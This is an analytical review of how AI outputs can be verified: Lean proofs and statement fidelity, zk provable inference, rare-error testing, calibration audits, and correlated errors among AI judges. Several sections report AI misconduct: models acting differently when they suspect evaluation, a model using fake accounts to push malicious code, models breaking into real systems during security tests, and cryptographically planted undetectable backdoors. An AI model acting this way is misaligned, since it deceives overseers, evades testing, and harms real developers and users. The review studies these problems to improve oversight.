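- **Representational fidelity** is whether the formal statement, with all its definitions, means what mathematicians were asking. An expert has to judge this.
- **Epistemic significance** is whether the result is new and matters. The research community decides this over time.

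Someone who reads a proof line by line also notices whether the theorem makes sense. Once a kernel checks the lines instead, somebody has to check the theorem's statement separately.

File size understates the work of auditing the August proofs. The statements that need human audit total 55.6 KB, against 20.6 MB of proofs, a ratio of 1 to 379. But the statements mostly avoid the standard library's definitions of their key notions and introduce 218 of their own, and an auditor has to compare every one of these with its usual meaning. One statement about the difficulty of a problem in cryptography has 40 of them, including its own version of a Turing machine. OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human specialist had reviewed it, although Kallel and El Louadi concede that the records don't prove this.

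Even very careful projects make mistakes here. Kallel and El Louadi cite the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof allowed a constant to vary from one packing to another when it should have been the same for every packing. As in the Goldbach example, the mistake was in the logic of "every" and "some".

The disputed August result is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says roughly that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Its formal statement is 223 lines long. Someone who knows both Lean and von Neumann algebras could read it in an afternoon, but would then probably need days to compare definitions. Within a day of the release, a critique appeared claiming that OpenAI's groups fail a condition that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it. Others found an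 apparent error in its group theory, and noticed that the critique looked machine-written and came from an institution that seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models who was right. As far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell, no qualified specialist had publicly said what the 223 lines mean.

But their account of the dispute has a gap. They say that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that OpenAI's groups satisfy it, and the critique must be wrong on that point. Any remaining doubt should be about the other definitions in the file. One of them covers a narrower range of cases than the textbook version, and a specialist would have to say whether the restriction matters. So the certificate had narrowed the dispute a great deal, even if the people arguing didn't make use of this.

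Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no tool could ever take over the job of checking fidelity. They adapt the argument from James Fetzer's 1988 critique of program verification:

1. A machine can compare a formal statement with a question only if the question is formal too.
2. Mathematicians' questions start out informal, so someone has to translate them.
3. A machine could check that translation only against another formal version, which would need checking in turn.
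4. So at some point a person has to judge that a formal text means what mathematicians meant.

The conclusion seems right, but it leaves open how much a person has to judge. If, for every definition that the library also has, OpenAI had proved in Lean that its own version is equivalent, people could have judged the library's version, which many mathematicians already use. Tests like the one with the number 9 also help.

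This matters for Kallel and El Louadi's forecast of a growing shortage of auditors. If specialists in a field can spare $H$ hours a year and an audit takes $a$ hours, they can do $H/a$ audits a year. With 200 hours and 20 hours per audit, they can do ten, even if AI produces a thousand certified results. Kallel and El Louadi assume that neither $H$ nor $a$ will change much for some years, but better use of shared definitions could reduce $a$ considerably. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from two cases at one company.

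### Proofs that do not match the written argument

Even when its formal statement is right, a Lean proof may take a different route from the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The claim is true, but their proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Anyone told only that Lean had accepted the translation would have thought the original argument was sound.

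They then compared OpenAI's September 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found two mismatches. In one lemma, the paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of one function using $m+4$ derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs $m+5$ and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound on a term involving pressure, using a different method.

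Bastounis and colleagues accept that the final Lean theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of the lemma can't rely on Lean for it and has to check it by hand. Two examples don't show how common such mismatches are.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so they built Pistis, a system that makes the formal proof follow the written one. The pieces of the written proof must cover the whole text, and each must make a single assertion and be translated faithfully. The formal steps must keep the original order and use earlier results where the written proof cites them. Scripts check some of these five conditions, and human experts check the rest.

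Mao and colleagues ran Pistis on the 92 propositions in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. In 127 blinded reviews, people favoured its proofs 2.89 times as often as those from an earlier project that also tried to follow Euclid. The work also uncovered at least 52 gaps in Euclid's proofs, including two mistaken citations in the translated text. A prover free to find its own proofs could have filled those gaps without anyone noticing. Mao and colleagues still think a formal proof can't be completely faithful, because it has to supply steps that the original leaves out.

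### Proving which model answered

Cryptographers can also prove something about the run of an AI model. Suppose a hospital pays for a well-tested scan reader, and the vendor secretly runs a cheaper one. The hospital could hardly tell from the reports alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to rule this out. The vendor first publishes a commitment $C$, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that no other weights can feasibly match. Then, with each answer $y$ to an input $x$, it supplies a proof that

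$$\text{there are weights } W \text{ such that } \mathrm{commit}(W) = C \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{run}(W, x) = y.$$

Anthropic uses a zkSNARK, a type of proof that is short and quick to check and can keep the weights secret. The hospital therefore doesn't have to rerun the model or even see it.

Generating an answer with a proof has typically taken at least 1,000 times as much computation as generating the answer alone. An earlier system, zkLLM, took around 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model of up to 13 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, reduces the overhead to between 70 and 95 times. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens (words or pieces of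 words) a second on a single chip. Few customers would pay 70 times as much for every answer, but they could ask for proofs of a random sample, as long as the vendor can't tell in advance which answers they will pick.

Such a proof does not show that an answer is right. If the scan reader mistakes an old scar for a tumour, FlashProve can still produce a valid proof that the model reported a tumour. The proof is useful when combined with a track record. A regulator could test the model with fingerprint $C$ on a thousand biopsied cases, and the hospital could then confirm that its reports come from that model rather than a later, untested update.

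### Which tasks can have a formal statement

People can state a task formally when success depends only on things they can define exactly. This is true of mathematics and of many tasks in computing and planning, such as designing a chip that multiplies correctly or drawing up a rota that never gives a nurse two shifts at once.

Formalising a proof can still be a lot of work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses a step in a well-known proof where one has to show that a computer can do a few simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time. The step is so obvious that the blog's earlier account of the proof left it out, yet formalising it is very complicated. This obstacle may not last, because after the post was drafted but before it was published, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much larger result of the same general kind.

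For software, it is often hard to know when the statement is complete. A programmer might require a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but nobody can be sure they have listed everything that "keeps patient records private" should cover. Kallel and El Louadi make the same point about cryptography, where a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification captures the security people wanted.

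A formal proof could not establish whether a patient has a lung tumour, because that is a fact about her body. An engineer could prove that a model's report stays the same when her scan is 1% brighter, but this would not show that the report is correct. Legal judgments and policy recommendations are hard to verify for a different reason, because people disagree about what would make an answer correct. A legislature could define "reasonable notice" as thirty days so that a program could check whether a landlord had complied, but doing so would change the law.

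## When testing cannot establish reliability

Without a formal proof, a hospital has to test its AI scan reader on cases with known answers. A few hundred cases are enough for a useful track record if the system errs fairly often and the cases resemble the hospital's own. Testing gets much harder when errors are rare, when the hospital also wants to rely on the system's confidence figures, when nobody knows the right answers, or when the tests don't resemble real use.

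### Rare errors

Suppose the scan reader gets through $n$ test scans without a mistake. If its true error rate is $p$ and the scans are independent of each other, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The verifier wants the highest error rate that the clean run leaves plausible, and by convention this is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

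For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean scans, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake. If an expert needs 30 minutes to establish the right answer to each, that is 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. A single mistake raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and the verifier then needs about 47,000 cases. Even a system that errs once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a mistake.

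Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the software fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

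Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extend the curve. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

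The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. But if two actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

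Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems", also from 1993. They asked what a clean record predicts. Suppose the verifier starts with no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally likely. After $t$ hours without failure, each value has a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging over them gives

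$$P(\text{no failure in the next } s \text{ hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. To be 99.99% sure of the next 1,000, the verifier would need about ten million hours without a failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

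Few verifiers start from total ignorance. If an earlier version of the scan reader got 20,000 scans right in a row, and the verifier counts each as half a new one, then 20,000 new scans are enough instead of 30,000. But nobody has tested whether half is the right weight, and a small change to a model could make the old record almost useless as evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the much vaguer risk that a model has severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims its developer didn't intend. It counts experience with earlier Anthropic models as evidence that the new ones are unlikely to have it. But it also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case experience with older models would mislead. Outsiders have a further difficulty, because the developer has most of this experience. In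 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and worked only from the report itself.

Some systems are easier to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input a month, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for their one-in-a-billion requirement. Testing an AI system that gives advice once a month could be this fast only if something could also mark each answer in a tenth of a second.

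A vendor could also release the scan reader in stages, to one hospital, then ten, then a thousand, and stop if something goes wrong. A popular system will get through 30,000 cases very quickly, but the right answers for those cases will still be scarce. A crash makes a flight software failure obvious, but a patient with a missed tumour goes home with a clean report, and somebody has to spend the 30 minutes checking the scan to find the error. Patients bear the risk in the meantime, and at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the first 30,000 of them will suffer three errors on average.

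### Confidence figures

A hospital can tolerate more mistakes if the system marks its doubtful answers. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the reports it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The hospital could then send every report with confidence below 95% to a radiologist. But someone first has to check the confidence figures, and Wang's paper *The Verification Tax* (April 2026) shows why this can take many more labelled cases (those with known right answers) than checking accuracy.

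Let $\eta(p)$ be the share of answers that are right among those with confidence $p$. The calibration gap at that level is $\Delta(p) = \eta(p) - p$, and the calibration error is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, over all the model's answers. Wang asks how precisely the best possible method can estimate this error in the worst case, which statisticians call the minimax rate. It is of the order of

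$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled cases, $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate, and $L$ limits how sharply the gap can change with confidence. If $L = 2$, for example, the gaps at 90% and 91% confidence can differ by at most two percentage points.

The cube root comes from balancing two errors. To estimate the gap near 90%, the verifier has to pool answers with similar confidence, so she divides the confidence scale into $B$ bins. In a wide bin, overconfidence at one end can cancel underconfidence at the other, which causes an error of up to about $L/B$. A narrow bin contains few answers, so chance alone causes an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. The best choice of $B$ makes both errors equal to $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$.

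For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, with $L = 1$ and 1,000 labelled cases, the formula gives an uncertainty about calibration of 3.7 percentage points. The same cases are enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about 0.7 points. Halving the uncertainty about calibration requires eight times as many labels.

Now suppose the developer cuts the error rate to 0.5%. The uncertainty about calibration falls to 1.7 points, but that is more than three times the new error rate. To keep the two in proportion, the number of labels has to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a model with a tenth of the errors needs a hundred times the labels. This is the "tax", which Wang sums up as "better models are harder to audit". That summary is true only for a verifier who wants the uncertainty to shrink in proportion to the error rate. Even detecting a gap as large as $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$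 labels, because a smaller sample probably contains no mistakes.

The result assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample and that the gap has no sudden jumps. A model that became unreliable only at exactly 99% confidence would break the second assumption. The proof that no method can do better also requires many of the confidence figures to lie near $1-\varepsilon$, and it leaves a logarithmic factor unsettled. Most importantly, the formula gives how uncertainty scales but omits the constant in front. Wang sets the constant to 1, so the finding that the improvements developers typically claim on 7 of 11 well-known AI tests are too small to verify is a rough guide at best.

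Wang's estimate of the data needed to test a medical system also looks too high. In the example, the system has a 5% error rate and serves ten groups of patients, the smallest making up 5% of the total. Wang calculates that checking calibration to within two points in every group would take 1.25 million labelled cases, while three large collections of chest X-rays together contain about 700,000. But the formula gives 6,250 cases per group, and a random sample of 125,000 patients would contain about that many from even the smallest group. Wang then multiplies by ten, as if each group needed its own sample of 125,000. Without that step, the existing collections are large enough.

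Wang also proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without any labels. Suppose two worlds have the same scans and the same reports, all with 95% confidence, but 95% of the reports are right in one world and none are right in the other. A method that uses only the scans and the model's output has to give the same estimate in both. The true calibration error is 0 in one and 0.95 in the other, so the estimate is off by at least 0.475 in at least one of them. Wang's general bound is one half, on a scale from 0 to 1, when $L$ is at least 1. The bound still applies if the model answers the same question many times or checks its own reasoning, or if a second AI grades the answers without labels.

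Wang's claim that self-evaluation carries "zero information" about calibration goes further than this proof. The bound is for the worst case, and a radiologist already knows that not every report is wrong. Someone who knows about lungs can learn a lot from unlabelled reports, but the proof shows that this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the model's output. In Wang's experiments with three models on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, higher confidence went with more correct answers, but confidence mostly didn't reveal how large the calibration gap was.

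The verifier can reduce the tax if she already knows that the model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere. She then has only one number to estimate, and the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of $m$. She can also reduce the tax by choosing which cases to label. Wang's method uses half the labels to find the confidence levels where the model is clearly overconfident or underconfident, and the other half to measure the gap there. This reduces the uncertainty to the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, or about 0.7 points in the example with 1,000 cases. But she must be able to pick cases by the model's confidence, which requires a large archive and free access to the model. According to Wang, no current evaluation framework supports this at scale.

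Often the hospital only cares whether confidence is above 95%, so it needs only the error rate among reports above that threshold. This error rate is a single proportion, so the rule of three applies again, and estimating it still takes hours of expert work.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these calculations assume that somebody can mark each answer right or wrong. This is harder than it sounds, even in theoretical physics, where the answers are definite. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with the specialist's own solution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the specialists rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in each case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

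A typical problem in this collection would take a world expert up to about a day, so rechecking a handful was feasible. But in the test with 30,000 cases, if the answer key is wrong once in 1,000 cases, even a perfect system will appear to make 30 mistakes. Someone has to investigate all of them before the verifier can conclude anything about an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Rechecking the disagreements also misses cases where the system and the answer key are wrong in the same way. This is unlikely for the physics problems, whose answers are numbers that are hard to guess, although Chandra and colleagues mention that some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems. With a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, two wrong answers always match.

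For many questions, the only answer key is expert opinion. Suppose two radiologists are each wrong about 5% of scans, independently of each other. They will disagree about 9.5% of the scans, and a perfect model would agree with each of them only 95% of the time. A model that agreed with one of them 99% of the time would be worse, since it would have to share most of that radiologist's mistakes. A majority vote among three such radiologists would be wrong about 0.7% of the time, which is a big improvement but still more than 70 times the error rate that the verifier wants to rule out. Even the 0.7% figure is optimistic, because all three radiologists are likely to miss the same faint tumour.

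Sometimes a system's output determines which cases are ever checked. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a tumour, and the model flags 80 of them along with 50 healthy patients. If the hospital takes biopsies only from the 130 flagged patients, it will discover all 50 false alarms and none of the 20 missed tumours. A random sample of 500 unflagged patients would include only about one of those 20, and no ethics committee would approve 500 biopsies to find it. The hospital could find missed tumours by following its patients to see who develops symptoms, but some would take years to appear, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

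A verifier can get around some of this by building a problem backwards from its answer. One contributor to *TheoPhysEval* supplied a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. Someone who starts with an equation and computes its curve already knows an answer, even if the solver is much better at physics. Similarly, a hospital could digitally insert a tumour into a healthy scan. But an inserted tumour looks the way its designer thinks tumours look, so a model could be good at finding inserted tumours but bad at finding real ones. The physics problem was the only one that no model solved, and Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

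### When the test differs from real use

The cases that a system meets can change after the test. A hospital may buy a new scanner, for example, or start screening younger patients. Wang suggests giving every audit an expiry date. If the verifier can tolerate a calibration error of $\delta$, and the error drifts at a rate $\lambda$, the audit remains valid for a time $\delta/\lambda$. With a tolerance of three points and a drift of half a point a month, the audit lasts six months. Retesting on schedule helps with slow drift, but not much with a sudden change such as a new scanner, and the verifier needs fresh labelled cases just to estimate $\lambda$.

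Someone may also want the test to give a misleading result. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults that no verifier can efficiently find by testing.

Recent language models raise a different problem, because they often recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

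Suppose a model gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving, and it suspects a test in all but 40 of them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% for its rate of misbehaviour in tests. But if suspecting a test could change the model's behaviour, only those 40 cases are direct evidence of how it acts without that suspicion, and they give a bound of about 7%. Getting back to 0.3% would take 25,000 tests, and even then the cases that raise no suspicion probably differ from real use in other ways.

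The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the tests are worthless. A model can consider a possibility without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. It may also suspect a test during real use, which would make the two situations more alike than they seem. The tests' value depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, a user of the forum LessWrong, discusses figures from Anthropic. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look inside its models for signs that they were treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

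Another LessWrong user, peralice, tried to measure the effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) by adding a line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With it, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

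*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. This may fit with peralice's result, since the line peralice added also revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour. If so, a verifier can't correct for test recognition by lowering every score, because a score may be too high or too low depending on what the model thinks the testers are looking for.

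Bad behaviour in a test is still worth taking seriously. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

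Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better in this scenario, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the test. Running the same test again can't settle the question, because the models would pass under either explanation.

An alternative is to watch what models do in real use, where there is no test to recognise. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between how models behave in tests and in use. This is probably the most direct check available, although it can only happen after release. Starting with a few users limits how many people an agent can harm, but a single agent with access to a real software project can still do a lot of damage.

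Monitoring also misses incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it only after coming across the missing transcripts in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

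UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood. These techniques may also be getting less effective. Monitors usually rely on reading an agent's actions and written reasoning, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

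## When the verifier relies on the same kind of AI

Most of these checks are expensive because they need expert time, and the obvious way to save it is to have another AI do the checking. Developers already do this on a large scale. Language models grade other models' test answers, filter their training data and watch them at work. A *same-kind verifier* is an AI checker built by similar methods, from similar data, as the system it checks. The argument against relying on one is short:

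1. A second opinion adds evidence only so far as its errors differ from those of the first.
2. AI systems built alike err alike.
3. So agreement between them is weak evidence.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose two systems judge the same false claims, such as "this scan shows no tumour" for patients who have one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the name *false agreement* for the event that both systems accept the same false claim. Its rate is

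$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each system accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if an error by one system makes an error by the other no more or less likely, and positive if they tend to err on the same claims. The product $p_1p_2$ is the share of false claims that both systems would accept if their errors were independent, and the rest of the formula is the extra share due to correlation.

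Take 10,000 false claims, a system that accepts 10% of them and a checker that accepts 5%. The system makes 1,000 errors. If the two err independently, the checker repeats 50 of these errors and catches 950. With a correlation of 0.3, the extra overlap is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 196 claims, so both accept about 246. The overlap can't exceed 500, because the checker makes only 500 errors in total. (It reaches 500 at a correlation of about 0.69. Two systems with different error rates can't have a correlation of 1.)

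A checker with $\rho = 0.3$ does not meet the earlier definition of independence of error, because it errs on 24.6% of the claims the system gets wrong but only 2.8% of the claims the system gets right.

Agreement between the two systems is still evidence that a claim is true. Suppose there are also 10,000 true claims, and both systems accept all of them. Of the claims that the system accepts on its own, 9.1% are false. Of those that both accept, 0.5% are false if the errors are independent, 2.4% if the correlation is 0.3, and 4.8% if the overlap is as large as possible. At a correlation of 0.3, wrongly assuming independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

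Even if its errors overlap with the system's as much as possible, this checker catches half of the system's errors because it is more accurate. If the error rates were reversed, a checker that accepted 10% of false claims might repeat all 500 errors of a system that accepted 5%, and catch none of them. So premise 1 is true, but a checker's errors can "differ" from the system's just by being fewer.

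### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers encountered premise 2 long before language models existed. Majority voting among separately written programs dates from the late 1970s. This method, which Butler and Finelli rejected as a shortcut to proving reliability, assumes that the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

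Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Shared teachers don't seem to explain this, because programs from different universities failed together too. The students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact mathematics but can give wrong results when a computer rounds. Knight and Leveson studied one small problem and concluded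 only that extra versions may still help, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was again in geometry. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Models from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

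Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because a majority vote of three programs failed on only 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Voting did help, but these averages overstate how much. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting protected against that program but not against a mistake that many programs shared. Of the possible trios, 68% never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, as you would expect if two members of a trio shared one mistake and outvoted the third.

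### Shared mistakes in language models

Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so testing whether models make the same mistakes requires separating shared errors from shared correct answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. One of their datasets, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match 33% of the time. The models actually matched 60% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

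The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the problem, because exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and people fall for the same ones too. But temptation doesn't obviously explain which models matched most. Models matched more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design, and more accurate models matched more often even when they had neither in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two.

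Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a more refined measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is how often two models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, and $c_{exp}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with the models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason for this trend, but the cause is still unclear.

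This is a problem for a verifier, who would naturally pick one of the best models to check another. The data are from 2025 and concern multiple-choice questions, so the trend may have changed since, though more recent results don't suggest that it has gone away.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads true or false from the model's activations. The average error correlation between two models was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes. With the simplest kind of probe, both models accepted 9.1% of the false claims, and their disagreements exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

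A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer but writes no text, with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Human labels can be wrong, however, and two models that correctly reject a bad label will appear to share an error. Rao and Callison-Burch accept that noisy labels could explain some of their results, and the same caution applies to every study that uses human labels to identify errors.

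### Panels of AI judges

If one AI checker isn't enough, a verifier might ask nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. To measure how much independent information the panel carried, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics,

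$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18 votes. Adding judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula never rises above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, however large $k$ becomes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a verifier would need labelled cases to know which member was best. Using only one judge from each family didn't help. The two judges whose errors were most alike came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

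All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Unanimity is therefore far from proof that the judges are right, but it is informative enough that a verifier with limited expert time should look first at the cases where they disagree.

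Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, since people often disagree about what a sentence implies. But the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, so this can't be the whole explanation. Panels of ten people drawn from the same annotators were equivalent to between four and six. This comparison favours people a little, because the annotators also set the standard for a correct answer. The nine models are also well behind the best now available.

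An entire panel can also fail more often than the average correlation between pairs suggests. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) collected the answers of 67 models from 21 providers to 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

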